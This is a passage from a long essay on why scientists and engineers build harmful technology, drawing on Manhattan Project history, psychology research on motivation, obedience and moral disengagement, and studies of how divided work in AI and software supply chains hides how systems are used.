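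On a more charitable reading, Oppenheimer may have been using "sweet" partly as shorthand for "feasible". If American physicists had found a design that worked, Soviet physicists could presumably find it too, and restraint was no longer safe. Bethe gave this reason for changing his own mind, without calling the design sweet. He thought that if hydrogen bombs were possible, the United States should have them first. Oppenheimer certainly didn't mean that the design's beauty had blinded him to its purpose. In the same week he called the hydrogen bomb "a sweet and lovely and beautiful job" from a technical point of view, but said he had always thought it a dreadful weapon.

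People who quote the phrase today usually leave out this context. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, in *the Oppenheimer Principle revisited*, treats the phrase as the creed of a whole technological culture. He introduces it as Oppenheimer's reply to a question about his motives, but Oppenheimer was explaining a committee's advice. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, used to paraphrase it when people asked about his own work.

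### Dyson and Teller

The physicist Freeman Dyson, who spent part of the late 1950s designing a spaceship propelled by atomic bombs, described the attraction more strongly than Oppenheimer did. In the documentary *The Day After Trinity* (1981), he said he had felt "the glitter of nuclear weapons" himself and that scientists who came to them found it irresistible. He spoke of holding the energy that fuels the stars and lifting a million tons of rock into the sky. He thought this gave people an illusion of limitless power, which he blamed for much of the trouble that followed. The scientists Dyson described are more like Weizenbaum's compulsive programmer, who wanted mastery, than like Feynman, who seems to have wanted the answer.

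Of these cases, Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist, was fascinated with one problem the longest. He was already pursuing the hydrogen bomb while the rest of Los Alamos was trying to build the atomic bomb. Bethe testified that he had hoped to rely on Teller for the theoretical work, but that Teller kept proposing new ideas and would not do the calculations everybody else had agreed on. The laboratory eventually let him pursue his own ideas with a separate group. Bethe called this "quite a blow" because so few people were qualified to replace Teller.

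Teller also left the clearest statement of intrinsic motivation from before Hiroshima. In a letter of July 1945, he wrote that he had no hope of clearing his conscience, that he had worked on the bomb "because the problems interested me", and that he couldn't claim he had simply done his duty. Because of its date, the letter can't be an excuse invented after the bombing.

By the autumn Teller had another argument. Galison and Bernstein, in *In any light*, quote his letter to Fermi of October 31, 1945, in which he wrote that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, scientists could only delay it by some years. He added that international control would be more stable if people knew the full extent of the problem. This reasoning suited him, since it implied that people who wanted control should also want the research. He may well have believed it, but he later played down his interest in the bomb. In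 1974 he told a biographer that he had not intended to work on it when he returned to Los Alamos in 1948. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eleven* says his work there indicates otherwise.

In October 1949, while Teller was travelling the country to recruit physicists, Oppenheimer wrote to a fellow committee member that the project had "long been dear to Teller's heart". Early in 1951 Teller made the discovery that Bethe called a stroke of genius, building on work that most historians credit partly to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. But Teller also deeply feared the Soviet Union. Both his politics and his curiosity gave him reason to build the weapon, so his case can't show which mattered more.

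### The people who did ask

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had worked out as early as February 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, and tried to put it out of his mind. He took up the work in Britain when Germany invaded Poland, because he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. He reached Los Alamos early in 1944. According to *Rotblat Account*, General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, said over dinner that March that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany. When he learned towards the end of the year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave, though he did not expect his departure to make any difference to the Allied bomb. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

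In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. From conversations at the time and afterwards, Rotblat concluded that the most frequent reason the others stayed was "pure and simple scientific curiosity". These scientists wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and planned to join the debate about the bomb's use only after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Still others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers.

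Rotblat's remark about curiosity described only the scientists "with a social conscience", whom he considered a minority, though people often quote it as if it described the whole laboratory. He thought the majority had no scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. If he was right, curiosity was mainly the reason that troubled scientists gave for putting off their moral concerns, and most scientists were never troubled enough to need a reason. However, he had no survey to support his claims about either group, and he wasn't allowed to discuss the matter during his last months at Los Alamos.

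Waiting for the test to succeed before arguing about the bomb was also a bad plan, because most of the argument was over by then. The test took place only three weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, and parts of the Hiroshima bomb left San Francisco by ship on the day of the test. That bomb used a different design, and the laboratory was confident enough in it not to test it first.

Much of that argument took place in Chicago. The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* notes that the main work on the bomb had moved elsewhere by 1943, which left the Chicago scientists time to think about what should be done with it. In June 1945 a committee of seven under James Franck, a German émigré and Nobel laureate, sent the government what became known as the Franck Report. The committee argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international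 control and start an arms race, and proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. Franck had served in the German unit that introduced chlorine gas to the battlefield in the First World War, and he came to regret it deeply.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist on the same committee, had helped start the project by getting Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt about a German bomb. In July he circulated a petition, which he and 69 colleagues signed, asking President Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. They began by noting that the danger of a German atomic attack, which had justified the work, was over. Feynman said this thought never came to him. But the petition did not reach Truman before Hiroshima, and its signatories objected to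 how the government might use the bomb without refusing to build it.

Oppenheimer sat on the panel of four scientists that considered a demonstration of the bomb. He told the 1954 hearing that the panel "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan" and had heard that an invasion was inevitable. The panel replied that being scientists did not specially qualify them to decide about the bomb's use, and that setting it off like a firecracker over a desert was unlikely to impress anyone. He recalled very little talk at Los Alamos about whether to use the bomb.

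The contrast between the two laboratories is probably the best evidence for step 2 in this history. The people in Chicago had much the same training, worked under the same secrecy and presumably loved physics as much as their colleagues in New Mexico, but they lacked an urgent technical problem to fill their days. The comparison isn't clean, because several of the leaders in Chicago were refugees who had already learned from experience what governments can do with science. But Los Alamos had many refugees too, including Bethe and Teller.

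### How much interest explains

In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, written for people working on AI, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) credits Oppenheimer with a real fear of the Nazis but also sees personal ambition. He suspects that Oppenheimer's later statements, that a scientist has to do such work and that the problem is too sweet to resist, were partly self-justification.

This fits Oppenheimer's speech on leaving Los Alamos in November 1945 better than it fits the hearing. He told his colleagues that they had done the job because it was "an organic necessity", which makes their decision sound inevitable. He also named other motives, including fear of a German bomb, curiosity and a sense of adventure. By 1954 the government was accusing him of having been too reluctant to build weapons, so a rule that scientists always go ahead made him look reassuringly normal. Under cross-examination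 about Hiroshima he gave yet another explanation: "I did my job which was the job I was supposed to do." He gave different accounts to friends, to his own lawyer and to a hostile one, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on any one of them.

Bethe's choices are more useful, because his interest stayed roughly constant while his circumstances changed. When Teller tried to recruit him for the hydrogen bomb in October 1949, Bethe was impressed by the technical ideas but deeply troubled. He talked it over with his wife and then with two friends, one of whom agreed with him that the world left after a war with such weapons would not be worth preserving, and he turned Teller down. He joined after the Korean War broke out in June 1950, although the design looked worse than it had the previous autumn. The war had persuaded him when technical interest alone had not, and he said his main motive was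 the hope of proving the weapon impossible. Four years later he still thought he might have done the wrong thing.

Rotblat came to put more weight on the war. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he repeated that some colleagues had wanted to see the theory tested, but said that many others changed their minds about the bomb as news spread of Japanese cruelty to prisoners. He believed that war makes people abandon their moral values, and that this probably applied even to Oppenheimer. He wasn't sure he would behave any better himself another time.

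On this evidence, the war explains why most of the physicists joined and why they found it acceptable to continue. Interest in the problem explains only why so many of them didn't notice when their original reason for joining no longer applied. When Wilson first came into his room, Feynman needed only three minutes to ask what the bomb was for. He didn't ask again because he was busy, happy and surrounded by people he admired, and nothing in the work prompted him to. The effect of enjoying the work is also hard to separate from the effect of working hard. Bethe mentioned only that the job was hard and that it seemed important for victory, and he stopped thinking about the moral questions just as completely.

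Posner (2026) takes a kinder view of the project's scientists in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, writing that they had deep concerns almost from the outset but felt powerless to impose limits. That fairly describes Szilard by 1945, but Bethe and Feynman both said they had no such concerns while they worked on the project.

Secrecy made it less likely that anybody else would raise the subject for them. When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily showed that the conversations reported in it were fabricated. The chief conceded that the file was worthless, but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed on a cover story, that he was worried about his wife in Poland. The one person who had acted on the news about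 Germany therefore could not tell his colleagues that he had.

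## What psychology shows about interest, obedience and excuses

Feynman's memories of Los Alamos can't settle whether he stopped thinking about the bomb because he loved the physics or because he was working so hard. Psychologists are better placed to separate such causes, because they can measure how much people enjoy their work separately from how much they are pushed, paid or ordered to do it. Their results mostly count against the idea that enjoyment makes people behave worse. People who find their work interesting seem to be somewhat more helpful than others, and no less honest. But nearly all of these studies measure lying, cheating or kindness to people nearby, whereas the "little Eichmann" argument concerns people who never think about the eventual consequences of their work.

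### Interest and honesty

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, probably the most widely used account of intrinsic motivation, arranges people's reasons for working by how far those reasons feel like their own. Some people turn up for no real reason. Some work for pay or approval, or to avoid feeling guilty or worthless. Others personally value the work, which Deci and Ryan call identified motivation, or simply enjoy it, which is intrinsic motivation. Most people have several of these reasons at once. An engineer who values tracking software because it finds lost children has thought about its use at least once, while one who enjoys the puzzle of building it may never have.

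The closest thing to a test on engineers is *Why Bonuses Promote Deviant Behaviors* (Gagné, Jauvin and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,024 developers in Canada at a video game company about why they put effort into their jobs. It also measured corner-cutting and moral disengagement, Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off their own moral standards. Developers who enjoyed their work more reported slightly less of both. The correlation with enjoyment was -0.11 for moral disengagement and -0.09 for corner-cutting, on a scale from -1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. Even this small link disappeared in a statistical model that included bonuses and every kind of motivation together. In that model, developers who personally valued the work still reported less of both, and those with no real motivation reported more.

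The keenest developers didn't score worse on moral disengagement, which suggests that absorption in the work doesn't make people careless about right and wrong in general. But the questions concerned conduct at the office, such as lying to help one's team or taking credit for a colleague's idea. A developer could answer them honourably without ever having considered how the game affects a fourteen-year-old who can't stop playing it. The study is also a single survey at one firm, so it can't show cause and effect.

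*Paths to the Light and Dark Sides of Human Nature* (Donald, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2021) combined 167 studies of about 75,500 people in homes, schools, sports teams and workplaces. It examined autonomy, a broad category that includes enjoying or valuing an activity and having a parent, teacher or boss who allows some choice. Autonomy correlated at 0.28 with helpful behaviour, which is fairly large for psychology, but at only -0.08 with harmful behaviour. The second correlation shrank to -0.02, effectively zero, once the researchers corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. On these figures, people who act from their own interests and values help others more but do about as much harm as anybody else. Few experiments have tested this, and their combined result was too uncertain to show any effect on helpfulness.

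Some narrower studies do link enjoyment with honesty. Gagné and colleagues cite one on competitions for new ideas, where entrants who took part out of interest made fewer moral excuses and behaved less unethically. *On Passion and Moral Behavior in Achievement Settings* (Bureau, Vallerand and colleagues, 2013) reports that athletes who play for enjoyment show more respect for rules and opponents and are less likely to cheat with performance-enhancing drugs. This is not very surprising, since people who love a puzzle have little to gain by faking the answer. The tracking engineer would probably never have fudged the figure of one person lost in two hundred, but that kind of honesty did not help the demonstrators.

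In this research, money and pressure look worse than interest. Sheldon, Sommet and colleagues ran three studies, with 628 people in total, for *Feeling Interpersonally Controlled While Pursuing Materialistic Goals*. People who pursued materialistic goals because of outside pressure consistently reported more immoral or unethical behaviour. That sounds much like Kurt Prüfer, the furnace engineer at Topf and Sons who worried about his commission.

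Creativity gives more cause for suspicion than interest does, because inventive people may also be good at inventing excuses. But the best-known research on this idea is hard to trust. Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely reported in 2012 that original thinkers cheat more. In 2023 the journal Psychological Science retracted a later paper by Gino and a colleague, which had claimed that cheating makes people more creative. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found that she had committed research misconduct. Another journal had already retracted a 2012 paper on honesty by Gino, Ariely and others because it contained fabricated data. Gino and Ariely both deny fabricating anything. Discussions of engineers still cite their work. *Unethical Engineering*, a University of Colorado Boulder student essay about why well-meaning people build harmful technology, relies on Gino for its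 model of ethical decisions and for an experiment in which students cheated more after watching somebody else cheat.

Other researchers have since found a weaker version of the link. Hameed, Arain and colleagues (2025), in *How and when does employee creativity relate to unethical pro-organizational behavior?*, ran two field studies with pairs of employees and supervisors. Creative employees felt more entitled, and employees who felt entitled were more willing to act unethically on their employer's behalf. Creativity probably has opposing effects, since it can go with wanting to beat one's colleagues, which encourages excuses, and with wanting to help people, which discourages them. Creative people also aren't necessarily absorbed in the problems they work on.

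### Harmonious and obsessive passion

A mild liking for one's job may be too weak a test of the argument, since Teller pursued the hydrogen bomb for years. In *Les Passions de l'Âme*, Vallerand, Blanchard and colleagues (2003) defined passion as a strong inclination towards an activity that people like, find important, and spend time and energy on. In Vallerand's theory, a passion is harmonious when people take it up freely and can fit it around the rest of their lives. It is obsessive when they feel an inner pressure to continue, either because their self-esteem depends on it or because they can't control their excitement. Weizenbaum's compulsive programmers, who slept on cots beside the computer, look obsessive. Feynman's passion seems to have been closer to harmonious, but he still forgot to reconsider his work on the bomb.

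Psychologists have written a lot about passion, but mainly about whether it is good for the person who has it. *The psychology of passion* (Curran, Hill and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 94 studies of outcomes for passionate people.

Bureau and colleagues looked instead at cheating, surveying 163 paintball players, nearly all male and most of them young. Paintball depends on trust, because a player who takes a hit must admit it and leave the game. The more obsessive players felt more arrogant while playing, and the more arrogant players more often wiped off the paint and carried on. In a second survey, of 296 British athletes, obsession was again linked to arrogance, and arrogance to cheating and fouling. Harmonious passion was associated with less arrogance among the paintball players, but not among the athletes.

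An obsessive paintball player cheats to beat an opponent he can see. Some engineers exaggerate results to get ahead of their rivals, but this is a different failing from overlooking the people a product affects. The surveys also relied on players' own reports at one point in time, which leaves open whether cheating and arrogance reinforce each other.

Research on political activists has tied obsessive passion to moral disengagement more directly. Environmentalists and American Democrats with an obsessive passion for their cause made more moral excuses, and those who made more excuses were more supportive of violence. *The role of moral identity in ideological obsession and violent extremism* (2026) adds six studies, whose participants included Republicans, Black Lives Matter supporters and American Muslims. Obsessive people more often identified with the role of a villain and supported political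 violence. In an experiment with 315 environmentalists, inducing an obsessive frame of mind increased both tendencies. Obsessive activists think constantly about their goal and excuse harm done for it. Curious engineers, according to the argument, think too little about what their work will lead to, so the findings probably apply better to engineers devoted to a cause than to those absorbed in a technical problem.

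*Passionately motivated reasoning*, a University of Manitoba thesis, found that people with a harmonious passion, the supposedly healthy kind, tended to choose information that favoured their activity and to be sceptical of information that threatened it. The thesis suggests that such people become defensive when somebody questions whether they should pursue the passion at all. If so, an engineer who loves the tracking problem might well read a news report about the ministry and decide that the journalist has misunderstood the software. The engineer would still have learned of the reported use, but passion would have made it easier to dismiss.

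### Goals that narrow attention

Step 2 of the argument is mainly a claim about attention, and there is good evidence that a demanding task makes people miss things. In 2013 Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla, many times larger than a typical growth, to one scan. Twenty of the radiologists missed it despite their skill at finding growths, and an eye tracker showed that most of the twenty had looked straight at it.

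A narrow goal can also affect how people treat somebody in trouble. In an experiment published in 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students to give a short talk in another building. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students who had plenty of time, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who believed they were late. Some students were going to talk about the Good Samaritan, but this made no clear difference to whether they helped. Some of the hurried students had seen the man, and some arrived visibly upset, but other people were expecting them.

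Psychologists call it goal shielding when people protect one goal by pushing others out of mind. In *Passion significance quest goal shielding*, Adam-Troian, Bélanger and Nisa tested it in an experiment with 416 people on support for violent environmental activism. Giving participants a greater sense of personal significance made them less inclined to suppress goals unrelated to the cause, and they then supported violence less. Goals may also change people's judgement, as well as their attention. *Motivated to disengage* argues that a demanding performance target can make a questionable act seem acceptable to people who notice it.

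These experiments varied hurry, instructions or a person's sense of importance, but not how interesting the task was, so they are better evidence about busy people than about curious ones. An engineer with a dull assignment and a tight deadline should be just as likely to miss the gorilla. That fits Bethe, who said only that the wartime job had been hard. The experiments also lasted minutes, whereas the tracking engineer had eighteen months and went home every evening. Limited attention can explain why someone misses a gorilla for a few seconds, but overlooking a customer for a year and a half probably needs some further explanation, such as never hearing anyone mention the customer.

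### What engineering students stop caring about

Education could be part of that explanation. In *Trained to Disengage?*, the sociologist Erin Cech (2010) followed 245 students who began engineering degrees in 2003 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Olin College and Smith College. The students rated how important various things were to a successful career, on a scale from 1 to 5. Between the first and third years, the average score for understanding how people use machines fell from 4.28 to 3.55, and the score for understanding the consequences of technology fell from 4.39 to 3.94. The score for professional and ethical responsibilities fell much less, from 4.31 to 4.19.

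The students still believed that ethics mattered, but they became less interested in users and consequences, which an engineer has to consider to notice an ethical problem. By the fourth year, they also cared somewhat less about helping people in need and being active in their communities.

Cech attributes the decline to the degree programmes. Students who thought in their first year that their programme took ethics, policy and the humanities seriously tended to keep more of their concern. In a 2014 article, *Culture of disengagement in engineering education*, she followed 326 students until eighteen months after graduation and reported that the concern did not return among those who took engineering jobs. She described a culture in which engineers treat social questions as irrelevant to "real" engineering, rank technical skills above social ones, and believe that success simply reflects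 talent and effort.

The fall in concern is convincing because the same students answered the same questions each time. It is less certain that the programmes caused it, as Cech claims, because she had no comparison group of history or biology students, who might also arrive idealistic and become less so. She measured each programme's emphasis by the students' own impressions, which, together with gender and college, accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in how much students' views changed.

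Cech's surveys of engineering students support the claim in step 2 that technical people pay less attention to how their work is used, but not the claim that love of the problem is the cause. The surveys didn't measure how much the students enjoyed engineering, and her explanation doesn't depend on students enjoying it. A bored student who hears for four years that users are someone else's subject would learn the same lesson as an enthusiastic one.

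### Milgram's volunteers

Some engineers build harmful things mainly because somebody in charge tells them to. In Stanley Milgram's basic experiment at Yale, 40 men volunteered for what they believed was a study of memory. An experimenter in a laboratory coat told each man to give another volunteer an electric shock for every wrong answer, increasing the shock by 15 volts each time. The supposed volunteer was an accomplice, and the shocks were fake. At 300 volts the accomplice pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped answering. Twenty-six of the 40 men (65 per cent) continued to the last switch, at 450 volts.

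Milgram explained this by what he called the agentic state. *The Psychology of Building Harmful Things*, an essay about technology companies, describes it as a shift in which people stop checking their conduct against their own moral standards and hold whoever gives the instructions responsible. This could easily describe an engineer who dislikes a project and does it anyway. It explains much less well why some engineers do more than anybody asked. Nobody ordered Fritz Sander at Topf and Sons to design a larger furnace, or the tracking engineer to think about pillars in the shower.

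The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher offer a rival explanation called engaged followership. They argue that Milgram's volunteers continued because they believed in the scientific project and identified more with the experimenter, who represented it, than with the man in the next room. On this view, the volunteers were still using their own judgement and thought they were helping with something unpleasant but worthwhile.

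Haslam and Reicher's best evidence comes from what the experimenter said when people hesitated. He had four set replies, which he used in order. He first asked the volunteer politely to continue, then said that the experiment required it, and by the last reply he was telling the volunteer he had no other choice. When Jerry Burger partly repeated the study, in work published in 2009, nobody who heard that last order went on. This would be odd if people were simply obeying orders, but only people who had already resisted three times heard it, so they were the most stubborn participants. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney therefore tested the replies separately in a milder online task, in which people had to apply nasty words to increasingly pleasant groups. Appeals to the scientific purpose kept participants going longer than orders did.

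Some results from Milgram's variations fit both theories. When the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone, only about a fifth of the volunteers went to the end, perhaps because his authority was weaker or because they felt less involved in a shared task. When two experimenters disagreed about whether to continue, nobody went to the end. Most volunteers later told Milgram they were glad to have taken part. Haslam and Reicher count this as evidence for their view, although by then Milgram had told the volunteers how valuable the research was.

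There is also evidence against Haslam and Reicher. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz studied interviews recorded immediately after the sessions and found that the most common explanation among people who had continued was that they hadn't thought the man was really being hurt. Far fewer talked about the importance of the experiment. Identifying with an employer may also matter less than identifying with science. Payne (2023), in *Doing Bad Things for Good Reasons*, studied professional workers and questioned earlier findings that those who identify with their organisation are more likely to behave unethically for its benefit.

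Even so, engaged followership fits enthusiastic engineers better than the agentic state does, because it treats enthusiasm as a cause. It predicts that people who believe in a project will take initiative, work late and improve the method. Feynman's young Army recruits did all of this once he told them what their calculations were for, although the group's way of working also changed in other ways. The theory also predicts that people will stop when they lose faith in the project or come to identify with those it harms, whereas someone in an agentic state should stop only when the authority stops.

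Believing in a project is different from being curious about a problem, though. A person can enjoy working with punched cards and care little about winning the war. Milgram's volunteers also knew what their switches were supposed to do, and they could hear the man pounding, so neither theory is about people who fail to notice the effects of their work. *Unethical Engineering* describes Clarifai, an AI company whose staff discovered that they were working for the US Department of Defense. Their chief executive confirmed that the military would probably use the software in autonomous weapons. According to the essay, one employee, Liz O'Sullivan, resigned the next day, while her colleagues had the same information and stayed. The essay's reasons why people in this position stay include obedience, high pay, fear of dismissal and work visas that limit their other job options.

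### Eight ways to excuse oneself

Bandura's theory of moral disengagement concerns people who have noticed a harm and need to live with it. He identified eight mechanisms, and *How and When Daily Abusive Supervision Affects Daily Organizational Citizenship Behavior*, a study of bad bosses, sorts them into three groups. People can redescribe the act, blur their responsibility or its consequences, or think less of the victims. If the tracking engineer learned that a ministry was following protesters home, any of the eight would be available:

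- Moral justification: the software also helps the police find terrorists, so working on it saves lives.
- Euphemistic labelling: the team calls its subject "person re-identification", which is the ordinary technical term, and never says that the program follows people.
- Advantageous comparison: watching a crowd through cameras is gentler than using tear gas on it.
- Displacement of responsibility: the ministry chooses whom to follow, and the managers chose to sell.
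- Diffusion of responsibility: forty people wrote the program, and the engineer only handled what happens behind pillars.
- Distorting the consequences: nobody has proved that any protester came to harm, and the engineer has not looked very hard for proof.
- Dehumanisation: the people in the footage are boxes on a screen, and losing one of them is an error.
- Attribution of blame: people who wanted to stay out of trouble should not have gone to the demonstration.

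Some of these euphemisms, such as the boxes and the term "re-identification", are standard in the field, and students learn them long before any ministry is involved. An engineer may therefore use them without having anything to hide, and can use the same words later if there is something to hide.

*The Psychology of Building Harmful Things* calls "we just build hammers" the most common excuse in technology work. The excuse places all the responsibility on the person who uses the tool. The essay argues that a recommendation algorithm built to hold people's attention is not much like a hammer, because programmers chose its goal. The excuse is harder to rebut for a general-purpose tool like the tracking software.

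People who readily make such excuses behave worse. In *Why Employees Do Bad Things*, Moore, Detert and colleagues (2012) developed a questionnaire that measures this tendency and linked it to a broad range of unethical behaviour at work. Gagné and colleagues adapted the questionnaire for their study of game developers. Payne found a similar link among professionals, and found that people who see being moral as an important part of who they are tended to make fewer of these excuses.

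But a person who has never connected the software with a ministry has nothing to excuse. Sander's appeal to the war to justify his furnace is a clear example of moral justification. Feynman, by his own account, made no excuse because the question never occurred to him. A questionnaire about excuses would therefore have identified Sander but not Feynman. The sixth mechanism, distorting the consequences, is an exception because it can include taking care not to find out about them. An engineer who suspects something and avoids the news is somewhere between the two men, and others would find it very hard to tell whether that engineer was avoiding the news or merely busy.

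### How directly the evidence tests the claim

The "little Eichmann" argument depends on a relationship between how much engineers enjoy their work and whether they think or care about the people who will use it. Gagné and colleagues measured developers' enjoyment of their work, and Cech measured whether students cared about users. Neither study measured both, and no other psychological study seems to have measured them in the same engineers.

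Researchers could test this with a simple experiment. They would give working engineers a programming task made fascinating for half of them and routine for the rest, with the same pay and deadline. The instructions would include a clue that the customer planned to use the result for harm. The researchers would then count how many people in each group noticed the clue, and how many of those asked about it. If the fascinated group noticed it less often, that would support step 2. If both groups noticed it equally often but the fascinated group asked about it less, the problem would be excuses or loyalty to the project. Given the evidence on helpfulness, the fascinated engineers might well ask more.

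## How divided work hides the use of a system

Researchers can plant a clue about the customer in an experiment's instructions, but many real instructions contain none because the people who wrote them didn't know the final customer either. The division of work hid very little at Topf and Sons. Software, however, can pass through several companies without anybody at the first one learning how the last one uses it, and usually nobody has conspired to hide this.

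### From the ministry's goal to the engineer's task

Suppose officials at the interior ministry want to know who organises demonstrations. They ask a firm for a system that can follow a person across the city. The firm supplies the cameras, storage and maps itself, but it licenses a program that recognises the same person in two videos. The company that makes this program has split it into parts, and the tracking engineer works on the part that deals with pillars and coats.

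Programmers have divided large systems into modules like this since the 1970s. A module hides its inner workings, so other programmers need to know only what goes into it and what comes out. Few large programs would get finished without this practice, but it also allows the engineer to do excellent work without knowing that the map exists.

Each module needs a measurable target, such as the share of people the software loses track of. Such targets rarely show what the system is for. Project Maven, the US Defense Department's programme for analysing drone video with AI, grew out of a modest target. Lawfare recounts that a startup received $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos for a demonstration that would "put a white dot on the screen" whenever a particular object appeared. The dot did not reveal how the system would be used, though the drone footage was a fairly strong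 hint.

Secrecy can then hide who the customer is. Fortune (2026) explains that intelligence agencies give people access to secrets only when they need to know them. Outsiders get even less access. When a reporter for The Intercept (2019) requested documents about Google's role in Maven, the Defense Department said it had found 5,000 pages but that the law did not require it to release them.

Ordinary commerce can also hide how a system is used. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that companies in an AI supply chain keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely because of commercial confidentiality. Some risks also appear only when a buyer combines several companies' products, so no supplier could have reported them. The paper is about buyers who don't know what their suppliers built, but a reseller has similar reasons not to tell a supplier who the customers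 are.

A general-purpose product has no single use to inspect, so even a completely open reseller could not solve the problem. The tracking company could visit every current customer, find only shopping centres, and sell to the ministry the following year. People at a company with many products can also start on work that has little to do with the military. Sofia Liguori, for example, did power-grid research before she turned to protest at Google.

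### Many hands

When many people contribute in different ways to what a large organisation does, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), writing about government officials, called this the problem of many hands. He thought the usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole, distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official's actions helped cause the outcome and, roughly, whether the official acted knowingly and freely.

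Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to computing in 1996, listing it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were the belief that bugs are inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and the way companies own software without being liable for it.

The problem of many hands can arise even when people know what they are working on, as many at Topf did. Hidden use is a different problem because it limits what people can know before any harm occurs. When the two coincide, each worker can truthfully claim to have contributed little and to have known little about how the system would be used. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result in AI supply chains as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) goes further and treats shared responsibility inside an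 organisation as a condition under which accountability is impossible. Under Thompson's test, however, several people can each be partly responsible.

### Somebody else's job

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects about how they thought about the harm their work might do. The engineers consistently acknowledged that harm was possible, but nearly always thought that dealing with it was the job of someone else in the supply chain.

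People who made general-purpose tools found it easiest to think this way. A researcher who had developed a way of improving other people's models said happily that the possible applications were "potentially endless", and could think of no misuses beyond those of machine learning in general. Another engineer compared himself to someone who makes a machine for making pipes, which puts him one step further from the harm than people who say they just build hammers. He didn't know how he could stop a customer from using the pipes as gun barrels, "because I didn't make the gun".

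Engineers who worked closer to the customer could see more of how a system was used, but colleagues shielded some of them from it. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for the defence industry said that programme managers acted as a buffer between engineers and users, so he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". When he was pulled into conversations with customers, he regarded it as a fault in the process.

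A researcher who worked on AI for the military worried about statistical bias in cyber weapons and wished his colleagues discussed it more. He worried less about how his customers chose whom to target. He was capable of moral reflection, but he applied it to his own part of the system.

One engineer did learn what a system with a neutral description was for. A client asked her team to build what it called "object tracking", and she watched the videos it had supplied for training the model. They showed garment workers who started at six in the morning and finished at nine at night, and she realised that the system would report them for taking a break. Nobody on her team refused the job, but they kept putting it off until the client went away. Her colleagues may never have watched the videos. The tracking engineer would have learned nothing by watching the test footage, because it shows paid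 volunteers.

Widder and Nafus conclude that modularity is a culture as well as a technique, and that it keeps engineers ignorant of the rest of a system by making one small piece of code the proper thing to care about. They found that this ignorance tended to fade when engineers left the role. One man who worked on a general-purpose framework said that when he told people he worked in AI, they asked whether he was getting people killed with drones. "You can't say it's not true because it is true", he admitted.

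These interviews suggest changing step 3 of the "little Eichmann" argument. Divided work hid some facts from the engineers, but more often they took the division of work to mean that certain facts weren't their concern. But the interviews can't show that modularity caused this attitude. An engineer who didn't care, or whose company cared only about growth, could give the same answers and use modularity as an excuse.

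An earlier and much smaller study found a similar gap between principle and practice. For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI. All six said that considering ethics was useful but that their development practices did not include it. A developer of medical software said he thought about ethics even less because of his field's strict regulations, since somebody had already done that thinking for him.

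### Engineers who did object

Some engineers reflect on the ethics of their work. *It's about power*, a second study by David Widder (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023), reports ethical concerns that 115 software engineers had about systems they had been asked to work on, and 21 of them gave longer interviews. They had programmed for an average of 17 years. Seventeen raised military uses, 14 privacy, 13 advertising and 11 surveillance. Their concerns ranged from a single bug to the belief that their whole industry should not exist.

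Many of the engineers acted on their concerns, usually without much success. An insurance client told one engineer to round off the map coordinates of houses. He realised that this would deny some people flood cover by mistake, and he had lost belongings in a flood himself. He suggested that the software answer "maybe" for houses near a boundary, so that somebody could check them. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

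Engineers had more success when they could present a moral concern as a business one. A machine-learning researcher worried that a project to identify people by their faces would assist surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too short-staffed to build an identification system, and they let him build one that only checked whether two pictures showed the same person.

Engineers who stayed quiet often gave practical reasons. They had families to support, or they held work visas and would have to leave the country if they lost their job and didn't quickly find another. Some were discouraged from complaining by hostile managers, and others didn't want to upset a nice boss. One interviewee was so distressed by what his employers asked of him that he vomited in the car park before work.

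The study shows that not all engineers are thoughtless about how their work is used. As Widder and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show how common such reflection is, because they recruited people who already had concerns, and an engineer who had never wondered about the customer would have had no reason to answer.

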